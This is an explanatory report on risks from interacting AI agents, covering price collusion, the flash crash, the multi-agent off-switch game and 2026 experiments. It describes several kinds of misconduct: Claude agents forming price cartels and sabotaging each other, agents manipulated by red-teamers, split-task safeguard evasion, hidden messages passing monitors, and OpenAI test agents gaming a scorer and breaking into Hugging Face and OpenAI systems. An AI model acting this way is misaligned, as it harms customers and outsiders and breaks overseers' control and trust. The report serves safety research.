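| **Information asymmetries** | A seller can't prove that a used car is sound, so nobody buys it | Ways to reveal private information that others can verify |
| **Network effects** | A news story loses accuracy each time another AI model rewrites it | Monitoring whole networks as well as single systems |
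| **Selection pressures** | Training that rewards beating others produces spiteful agents | Testing agents with many different kinds of partner |
| **Destabilising dynamics** | Trading programs react to one another's sales and prices collapse | Automatic pauses when behaviour passes a threshold |
| **Commitment problems** | Nobody can call off an automated counterattack after a false alarm | Limits on what agents may commit to |
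| **Emergent agency** | Three narrow chemistry tools together can design a poison | Ways to measure the goals and abilities of a group |
| **Multi-agent security** | One hijacked agent passes harmful instructions to the next | Attacking groups of agents in tests before release |

In the report's ambulance experiment, one model learned the American rule of pulling over to the right, and the other learned to pull over to the left, as in India. They blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Telling both models which country they were in would presumably have solved the problem. The Cooperative AI Foundation expects miscoordination to decline as agents get better at communicating, but more capable agents may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases their goals run counter to the result we want.

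### Petrol prices in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations by mid-2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) studied its effect on prices without knowing which stations had adopted it or when. They looked for stations whose pricing had changed abruptly in ways typical of software. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread. Because stations might adopt software for reasons that also affect their profits, such as a new competitor nearby, the researchers relied on whether a brand's headquarters had adopted it, which depends less on conditions at any one station.

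Adopting the software raised margins over wholesale prices by 9 per cent at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28 per cent, but only if both adopted it. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, that increase would add about €1.10 to the price of a 50-litre tank. Stations with no local competitor saw no increase. This is the most informative result, because software that was only better at predicting demand should have raised their margins too.

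A fast response to price cuts could produce this pattern without any communication. Suppose two stations each earn €100 an hour when both charge a high price and €60 when both charge a low one. A station that undercuts the other earns €150 an hour until its rival matches the cut. Over 24 hours, undercutting pays only if the rival takes more than 10 hours and 40 minutes to respond. If the rival's software responds in 15 minutes, the station that cut its price makes about €1,460 that day instead of €2,400.

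The Cooperative AI Foundation took the study as strong evidence that the programs had adapted to collude. But Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one outside developer, a2i Systems. If competing stations bought the same product, its design might have kept prices up without any program learning to do so. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that the effect took a couple of years to develop, about as long as human sellers took in an earlier study. That suggests gradual learning, but the managers who adjusted the software could have done the learning.

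Simulations show that programs can learn this by themselves. Economists mostly use Q-learning, in which a program estimates how profitable each price will be in each situation and updates its estimates with experience. Competing programs that know only their own past profits often settle on prices above the competitive level. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) points out that nearly all these simulations give every firm the same program, and most include only two firms, although collusion is harder to sustain among many. The programs also can't learn to collude while they are still trying prices at random, because a rival that sets random prices does not punish a price cut. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) discusses further doubts about the results' robustness, including evidence that pricing programs may earn less when some competitors follow fixed rules.

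So cartel-like prices don't require intelligence, intent or a secret meeting. But a Q-learning program's behavior is weak evidence of what a language model would do in the same market. The language model may have learned about cartels in training, before it enters the market, and it could message its rivals. It might also avoid colluding because its developer trained it to obey the law.

### The flash crash

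On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart*, a statement by Chilton (2010), then a commissioner of the US futures regulator. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the firm used a program that sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

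The rule works well if high volume means there are plenty of buyers. After a minute in which 10,000 contracts changed hands, the program would sell 900, and after a minute with 50,000 it would sell 4,500. That day, much of the volume came from high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell within seconds. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but ended up with only about 200 more, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Because they were passing the same contracts back and forth, volume rose without many new buyers, and the first program sold faster.

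The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the official findings quoted by Mother Jones (2010). The fall spread to shares because traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap contracts and sold the shares. At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices soon recovered.

People still disagree about the cause of the crash. Chilton said there was "no one culprit", and that bad economic news from Europe had already unsettled the markets. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry doubted the regulators' account of contracts being passed back and forth. Later research cited by the Cooperative AI Foundation concluded that high-frequency programs contributed to the crash but did not start it.

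Each program did roughly what its owner had instructed, so the failure was in how the programs interacted. But a price limit in the selling program might have prevented much of the damage. If so, the crash would not meet Google DeepMind's strict definition of structural risk, which excludes harms that one person could have prevented by acting differently.

After the flash crash of May 2010, regulators introduced a five-minute halt for any share whose price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Such a halt works when an exchange can stop all trading and people can use the time to find out what is happening. No exchange can stop AI agents that belong to many companies and interact on the open internet, and a pause comes too late if they have already released something dangerous.

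### Safe agents in an unsafe group

A property is compositional if a group always has it when all the group's members do. Being made of steel is compositional, but weighing less than a kilogram isn't. Safety is non-compositional if even one group of individually safe agents is unsafe, so calling it non-compositional doesn't imply that most such groups are dangerous.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves this with deliberately simple mathematics and an example that needs only three capabilities. Suppose one office assistant can read salary records but can't send anything outside the company, while another can send emails but can't read the records. Neither can leak the records alone, but together they can. A diagram with arrows between pairs of capabilities can't represent this danger, because an arrow from "read" to "leak" would mean that reading was enough. The diagram has to show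 that leaking requires both reading and sending. In practice, checking each component before connecting them doesn't guarantee that the combined system is safe.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) goes further and shows why no list of approved agents can solve the problem. Suppose two agents each hold an encrypted file of weapon designs, and two others each hold a key. Key 1 opens only file 1, and key 2 opens only file 2. A regulator wants a list on which any two agents are safe together, and which includes every agent that belongs to a safe pair. The holders of file 1 and key 2 are safe together, as are the holders of file 2 and key 1, so all four must be on the list. But the holders of file 1 and key 1 are dangerous together. The regulator could ban both key holders, but that would also forbid harmless pairs. A monitor that could see everything the agents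 did would avoid this choice, but agents often belong to different companies.

People have already exploited this weakness. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues tried to get AI models to write code with security holes. A capable model with strong safeguards and a weaker model without them each succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time. When the researchers gave the difficult but harmless-looking parts to the first model and the rest to the second, the success rate was 43 per cent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) describes a hacking group that did something similar in a real spying campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The hackers had Claude split the work into innocent-looking tasks and gave these to other copies of Claude.

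Adding more agents as checkers may help less than expected. If two checkers each miss one bad action in 100, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 10,000. But if the second checker is a copy of the first and misses the same actions, it adds nothing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) also notes that training each agent to behave well does not guarantee that the system they form will behave well.

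### When agents stop waiting for permission

An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gave a reason for an agent that is unsure what people want to choose to be corrigible. Suppose it thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its human overseer and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it waits and the overseer knows the action's value, she will allow it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 6 on average.

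Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, show that this reasoning can fail when there are two agents. They allow for a human who makes mistakes. If an action is worth *u*, she approves it with probability

e^(*u*/*β*) / (e^(*u*/*β*) + 1),

where a higher *β* means more mistakes. Suppose the agent's belief about *u* follows a bell curve with average *μ* and standard deviation *σ*. The agent waits if *μ* is between −*σ*²/2*β* and *σ*²/2*β*, and otherwise it is confident enough to act or switch itself off. With *σ* and *β* both set to 1, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5.

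They call an agent individually corrigible if, when every other agent is off, it does at least as well by waiting as by acting or switching off. A group is corrigible if everyone waiting is a Nash equilibrium and if, in every equilibrium, no agent would do better by acting or switching off than by waiting. They consider only equilibria in which agents don't choose at random.

In their example, two agents each control an advertising campaign and answer to the same marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for her decision or scrap it. Both agents want what is best for the company, but each expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40 per cent of the budget and the second gets 60 per cent. The table lists the gain agent 1 expects for the company, followed by the gain agent 2 expects.

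| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 launches** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 scraps** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 scraps its campaign, agent 1 prefers to wait, because 0.49 is more than 0.48. The same is true with the agents swapped, so both are individually corrigible. But if agent 2 launches, agent 1 launches too, because if it waited, the manager might run only the second campaign, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 2 reasons the same way, and both launching is the only equilibrium. Each agent expects this to turn out worse than if both had waited, much as both fishing companies did worse by overfishing the lake. Unlike the companies, the agents have the same goal and differ only in what they believe.

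Corrigibility carries over to the group when the value of running both campaigns is exactly the sum of their separate values, because agent 2's choice then adds the same amount to each of agent 1's options and can't change which is best. A small departure from that sum is enough to break this. For example, if an agent expects its campaign to be worth 0.40 and running both adds a bonus of 0.15, its campaign adds 0.55 when the other is running. That is over the limit of 0.5, so the agent stops waiting.

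The result depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the best option, neither agent could gain by launching instead of waiting, however pessimistic it was about the other campaign. The model also assumes that the agents choose at the same time, can't talk to each other, know each other's beliefs and can bypass the manager. The advantage of launching is small in this example, and letting the agents communicate might remove it. Agrawal and his co-authors did not test real AI agents, which may not calculate this way.

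An earlier version of the paper has a more alarming example, in which two countries' AI systems respond to a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for human approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Agrawal and colleagues note that both waiting and both acting are equilibria. Each system should wait if it estimates a probability above one third that the other will wait. Each side also needs a reason to trust the other, so better human judgement would not be enough.

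### Two other approaches

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) begins with the larger system that might fail, such as an electricity grid with many AI systems connected to it. It includes Agentology, a set of symbols for diagramming how AI systems interact. Researchers can draw a grid with these symbols, but the symbols aren't yet defined precisely enough to calculate the grid's behavior from the diagram. The paper describes its list of risks as incomplete and leaves the search for general patterns to later work.

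*Agentic Microphysics* (2026) proposes a method instead of a list. Researchers would study how agents respond to one another locally, then change one condition at a time to find out what causes a population-wide pattern. To study petrol prices, for example, researchers could keep the pricing programs the same and vary only how quickly they respond to a rival's price cut.

This would address a weakness of the Cooperative AI Foundation's taxonomy, which lists possible causes but not how much each contributes. It lists the flash crash under both network effects and destabilising dynamics, and a regulator would want to know which mattered more. The taxonomy is more useful for choosing a type of remedy, since better communication helps agents with the same goal but could make collusion easier.

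### Which of these risks could be existential

Hammond and his co-authors deliberately chose concrete, small-scale examples. People can notice and recover from most of the harms in them. Drivers who overpay for petrol can complain to a competition authority, and the stock market recovered from the flash crash the same day. Blocked ambulances and garbled news stories are serious, but it is hard to see how they could lead to extinction without some further disaster.

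Military conflict is the clearest exception. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were dead. A false alarm in a more automated version could set off something like Critch's "flash war". Human supervision does not always prevent such errors. In 2003 an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board, although its operators had a minute to override it. The Cooperative AI Foundation also cites simulations in which language models played the leaders of eight countries. All five models tested escalated conflicts in some form.

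Collusion could become an existential risk if AI systems meant to check each other instead helped each other escape human control. In one experiment in the report, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model undetected 26 per cent of the time. Better alignment would remove much of this danger, because aligned systems would have no reason to hide sabotage from their principals. Research on collusion is therefore mainly valuable in case alignment fails.

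Groups of agents could also make it easier to build weapons capable of mass killing, by combining skills that developers had kept apart. This requires either a malicious person or a group that develops dangerous goals of its own. In early 2025, Hammond and his co-authors knew of no group of advanced agents whose collective goals or abilities posed an obvious risk. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, now expects groups that go wrong to tend towards ambitious goals, because an agent with an ambitious goal needs help more. He admits that the evidence is mixed, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had only the modest goal of cheating on a test.

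He also worries about many copies going wrong at once. If hundreds of agents at an AI company work on the same code, something in that code might trigger the same bad behaviour in all of them, even if none had a hidden plan beforehand. He recommends monitoring them with a different model, preferably from a different family. The damage such a failure could do depends on what the agents control, which is a great deal if they write the next generation of AI systems.

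The report's section on selection pressures comes closest to Critch's production web, in which companies that hand control to machines outcompete the rest. But the research there is mostly about how competition shapes the character of individual agents, such as whether they become spiteful. Much less of it is about how an economy could select for companies that no longer need people, although that version of the problem is the most likely to be permanent.

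## Experiments with groups of AI agents in 2026

When Hammond and his co-authors wrote their report, most of the evidence came from simple pricing and trading programs and small tests of language models. By 2026, language models could work for hours with their own computers and email accounts, and researchers could watch whole groups of them fail. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers the widest range of experiments, all with the company's own Claude models.

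### Prices, queues and unshared facts

One experiment tested whether language models would collude on prices, as simpler programs do. Three to eight agents sold goods in a Bertrand game, in which customers buy from the cheapest seller. Each agent paid a wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. Each seller can gain by undercutting the others, so in theory prices fall until they are barely above 10.

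When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny. The agreement on minimum prices is clear evidence of collusion, but the matching is weaker evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price under full competition, and Anthropic did not publish how far above 10 the prices stayed.

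In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a computer system that could handle only a limited number. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. This resembles the overfished lake, since an agent that made fewer requests would only have lost its place to the others.

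Agents with a shared goal also failed. In a "hidden profile" task, a group has all the facts it needs between its members, but the facts they all know favor the wrong answer. For example, four agents choosing between two flats might all know that the first is cheaper and larger, while each knows of one serious fault in it that the others don't. If they discuss only the facts they all know, they will pick the wrong flat.

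Anthropic ran 400 such discussions per model, with four agents in each. Groups of Mythos 5, one of its most capable models, chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time, worse than a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the agents could weigh the evidence well enough. When groups chose wrongly, agents had either withheld their own facts or given way once the group seemed to agree.

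Making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter could also make them easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this separately by having an agent choose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent. Mythos 5 did well on both tests, which suggests that an agent can become better at listening to dissenters without becoming more gullible.

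### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In the experiment with the most severe conflict between agents, three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. Each copy started without being told about the others. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. They disabled each other's accounts, shut down each other's programs and disguised their own software as a rival's. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Agents that made peace often removed their malicious software, left written apologies and asked for a human to step in.

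The 98 per cent figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before restoring the others' access and agreeing to a truce. Anthropic concluded that its Mythos models were not strictly better at making peace, because they were also better at locking others out and could do it sooner.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce by holding a contest to see which language made the program run best. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for a test that would favour Rust but seem neutral. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their users had asked for. This was better than sabotage, but the agents had decided among themselves something their users should have decided.

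TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war* collected reactions from security companies. Seemant Sehgal, who heads one of them, said conflict was foreseeable when autonomous systems had competing objectives and the means to act on them. That is a fair criticism of anyone who was surprised, but the set-up cannot fully explain the outcomes, because they differed greatly between models that had the same objectives and means.

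### Why copies make the same mistake

Anthropic traces several of these failures to conformity. Two copies of a model differ only in what they have read and in the software around them, so when those are alike, the copies tend to do the same thing at the same time. When 30 agents started building a computer game together, 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents that could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time.

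Conformity explains the shared name better than it explains the flooded queue. An agent gains nothing by choosing the same name for a piece of code as 17 other agents, so incentives can't account for that choice. But each agent did gain by asking for a place in the queue more often, so a varied group of agents might have flooded it too.

*Theory of Scene* isolates the mechanism in a separate set of experiments. Two copies of a model had ten moves to collect eight coloured balls. They moved at the same time and could not talk, and if both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With no randomness in their answers, the copies never finished. They reached for the same ball, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. Calling one "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help.

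Adding randomness helps only with this version of the task. If each agent picks ball *k* with probability *p*ₖ, the chance that both pick the same one is

*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*₈².

The chance that both agents choose the same ball is smallest when all eight balls are equally likely. It is then 1/8, so the agents avoid each other seven times out of eight. But if the ball is heavy and they have to lift it together, the same randomness brings them to the same ball only one time in eight. The chance of meeting and the chance of avoiding each other always add up to 1, so no amount of randomness is good for both tasks.

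The successful remedy was to have each agent work out from the scene whether the task required splitting up or working together, and then use its label to choose its part. Agents that did this succeeded in 99.6 per cent of trials, compared with 71.1 per cent for agents that tried to predict each other. So conformity is sometimes easy to fix, provided the agents have different roles and can all see the same situation.

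Conformity is more dangerous when the shared choice is a mistake. Suppose each of 100 agents runs one power station and has a 1 per cent chance each day of shutting it down by mistake. The grid fails if it loses ten or more stations.

| | Average stations lost per day | Chance that none fails | Chance that at least ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agents fail independently** | 1 | 37% | 1 in 13 million |
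| **Half of the risk is shared** | 1 | 60% | 1 in 200 |
| **Agents always fail together** | 1 | 99% | 1 in 100 |

In the middle row, something makes every agent fail on one day in 200, and the rest of the risk is independent. The grid loses an average of one station a day in all three cases, so testing the agents one at a time would not reveal any difference. When errors are shared, most days have fewer failures, which could make the grid look safer, but a blackout is tens of thousands of times more likely than if errors were independent.

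Correlated failures sometimes make a system more reliable. If losing a single station would bring down the grid, the grid would fail on 63 per cent of days with independent agents, but on only 1 per cent with agents that failed together. Shared errors are dangerous when a system can absorb a few failures but not many, and people design most important systems that way.

Using models from different companies reduces the problem less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies,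 which suggests that the problem could grow as models improve.

They also simulated employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the difference may not all be error.

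Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions and finds an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for two human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. If *n* forecasters make errors of the same typical size with correlation *ρ*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

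*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*.

The variance falls by only 15 per cent for the three models, compared with 53 per cent for three people with a correlation of 0.2, so consulting a second and third model adds little.

Some of the evidence for conformity may be exaggerated. Earlier research had described language models as an "artificial hivemind" because their answers to open-ended requests were so alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this research compared those answers with answers to unrelated requests, when any two answers to the same request will have a lot in common. Some excess similarity remained after they corrected for this, and changing the prompt made the answers more varied. Anthropic's examples have a similar weakness because they don't include a comparison with people. Thirty programmers starting the same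 game might also choose similar names, though it seems very unlikely that 18 would choose the same one.

### Organisations that behave worse than their members

In a series of 12 business tasks, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that groups of AI agents behaved worse than one copy of the same model working alone (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*). Conformity can't explain this difference. Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic.

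In ten of the tasks, a team of AI consultants advised a client. The researchers based each one on a case in which an American federal agency had penalised a company. For example, one client was a regional bank that wanted to grow and raise its profits, as the lender Countrywide had done by making discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, a software team built one system to recommend news articles and another to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. False stories attracted more readers than true ones, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending the patient home, so the team had an incentive to do harm in both tasks.

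Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents met business goals better than a single Opus 4.1 agent but scored worse on ethics, which was measured mostly by how well the work fitted Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap was 2.92 points on a 1-to-7 scale. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored well on ethics, but this explained only about a fifth of the gap. Human raters who did not know which proposals came from a group also judged the groups' proposals less ethical.

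The transcripts suggest two reasons. First, managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and an agent that only had to search the web or project revenues had no reason to think about who might get hurt. An agent working alone handled the whole problem and always considered the ethics. Second, when some agents in the groups objected, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped sending them emails. In one run of the news task, an agent approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible, although it had written a more balanced method itself. Adding reviewers did not close the gap between groups and single agents.

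Shen and colleagues then repeated the tasks with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table shows how many points lower than single agents the organisations scored on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Consultancy** | 48.3 | 4.5 |
| **Sepsis treatment** | 15.4 | 0.7 |
| **News recommendations** | 14.2 | 14.2 |

The newer model almost removed the gap in two settings. In the news task, single agents and organisations improved equally, so the gap stayed the same. The two OpenAI models in the study had no consistent gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly even on its own and GPT-5-Mini had trouble working in a group. The study shows that an organisation can be less ethical than its members, and that the size of the difference depends on the model and the task.

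### Two weeks with agents that anyone could talk to

Anthropic's and Shen's agents dealt mainly with one another. In February 2026, for *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty AI researchers spend two weeks talking to six agents and trying to trick or break them. The agents had long-term memory, email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and almost complete control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus.

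Most of the agents' mistakes came from failing to identify whom to obey. One agent refused to give a stranger the social security number contained in an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it. Another gave a stranger a list of 124 emails after he claimed to be in a hurry. A researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner, opened a new private chat, and got the agent to wipe its memory files. When a non-owner asked an agent to delete a secret, the agent disabled its owner's email program and reported success, although the email with the secret was still on the server.

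Other failures needed more than one agent. Two agents told to reply to each other kept replying for at least nine days. An agent mistook its own messages in a shared channel for a twin's and began to publish its own code for comparison. In the case most relevant to larger groups, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt rules stored in a document he could edit. He later added a holiday on which the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it tried to. It also sent the document to another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a possible way to control that agent too.

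Contact between agents sometimes helped. One agent noticed that a researcher was making the same suspicious requests to it and another agent, and warned the other, which became more careful. But when someone emailed the same two agents claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account, they checked by asking the owner on that account. An impostor would have given the same answer, and the agents treated their agreement with each other as further proof. They were right to reject the email's claim, but the second agent added no safety because it made the same mistake as the first.

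Shapira and colleagues chose cases to show that such failures can happen, and did not estimate how often they do. They describe OpenClaw, the software the agents ran on, as an early version with many bugs. People prompted most of what the agents did, and the agents had far more freedom than a careful owner would allow. In *State of the Claw*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, recommends that owners restrict who can give an agent instructions, isolate agents that several people use and keep secrets away from them. Those steps would have stopped many of the attacks, but they would also have made the agents much less useful for dealing with strangers, which businesses will want many agents to do.

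### Whether better models will be enough

The results partly support Christiano's expectation that aligned and capable AI would help with many of the problems that remain. Mythos 5 shared information and usually made peace, and Opus 4.5 kept most of its ethical behavior when it worked in a team. Companies also have good commercial reasons to continue this work, because customers won't pay for a team of agents that sabotage each other's code or reach the wrong decision when all the facts are available.

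The collusion on prices is different because the agents served their principals well, at customers' expense. A more capable and more faithful agent might collude more skilfully. If Critch is right about what companies will pay for, research money should go first to failures like this one, which harm outsiders. The news task in Shen's study has the same structure, and it is the task on which the newer model left the gap unchanged.

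Progress also depends on what developers train for. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude in business skills and in resisting manipulation by other agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. Training meant to fix one problem between agents had apparently made another worse, and testing one agent at a time might not have revealed this. Anderson found that developers' published safety reports contained almost no tests of groups of agents, apart from this competition and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5.

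Agents that avoid each other can also appear to be cooperating if they are judged only by how many of their code changes are accepted. When Anthropic had up to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed hundreds of conflicting changes that were not accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 both collaborated and had a high rate of accepted changes.

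None of these experiments measures existential risk. The worst outcomes were lost profits, bad advice and damaged test computers, and people could end every experiment by switching it off. The link to extinction is plausible mainly where AI systems that share a blind spot monitor other AI systems. Researchers could test for shared blind spots directly by planting rare acts of sabotage in a large software project and comparing two equally accurate groups of monitors, one made up of copies of a single model and the other of different models. They would report how often every monitor in a group missed the same act, because average accuracy would be the same for both groups.

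## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

In Anthropic's experiments, researchers had put the agents in contact with one another. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in separate tests found each other without permission, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Two accounts of the break-in appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

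### The test and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a known weakness and asks it to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved this way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough computing budget to work for days, and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

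OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could hack, so it tested them without the filters that block dangerous work in its public products. Anderson notes that the models also had "reduced cyber refusals", which made them less likely to turn down hacking tasks. The monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble were not running during these tests.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could read it. More than 50 agents were exchanging messages within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

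They soon worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face, joined by about 700 agents. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

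METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it** | 97 |
| **Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Obtaining shared infrastructure or login details** | 66 |
| **Following another agent's assignment** | 25 |
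| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

The main motive was the scorer in about 60 of them and solutions or earlier attempts in about 30. METR did not have time to check these classifications closely.

Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same moment. METR could not find out why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day. Some agents then attacked OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator control of a research cluster before the company noticed on 19 July.

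OpenAI had earlier warnings. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May. According to the technical report that OpenAI published with its summary, on 27 June staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym agents that were using another company's software as a message board, and the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July, the company rebuilt that software after an outage, which erased the board. The managers in charge did not know what the board was, and agents set up a new one within about a day after testing resumed.

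### How reliable the accounts are

OpenAI chose which dates the outside investigators could examine, agreed on seven questions with them, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, objected that work done on these terms was not truly independent. One pointed out that the investigators could not study how the behaviour had arisen or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

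The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. METR took a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. Its account of motives is less reliable, because the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained false records that agents had created while practising ways to fool the scorer. The forgeries METR found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find.

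### What each agent did and what the group added

The individual fault was reward-seeking, meaning that the agents tried to get a high score by whatever means worked instead of doing the task as intended. The evidence for this is strong. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common during the research model's training, and that some of it had earned rewards. None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other:

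(93 / 198) / (7 / 700) ≈ 47.

Agents had also accessed systems without permission before the July group existed. In May, an agent in training used a stranger's leaked login details to search Hugging Face for a file it needed. OpenAI mentions no help from other agents in its account of the incident.

Working as a group also let the agents use each other's discoveries. The evidence for this is also strong, because METR could trace ideas from one agent to the next. One agent found login details, a second reproduced another agent's discovery and passed it on, and a third took over coordination. An agent near the end of its budget handed its notes to a new agent with the same task, so projects outlasted the agents that had started them. Some experiments required more than one agent. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't observe what the scorer does next, but it can arrange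 for other agents to find out.

It is unclear how much this cooperation helped. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined, and they sometimes interfered with each other. Anderson also cites Anthropic's finding that agents working together discover about as many software weaknesses as agents working separately with the same total computing budget. He thinks groups have a larger advantage in real attacks, where they can try many things before the defenders respond.

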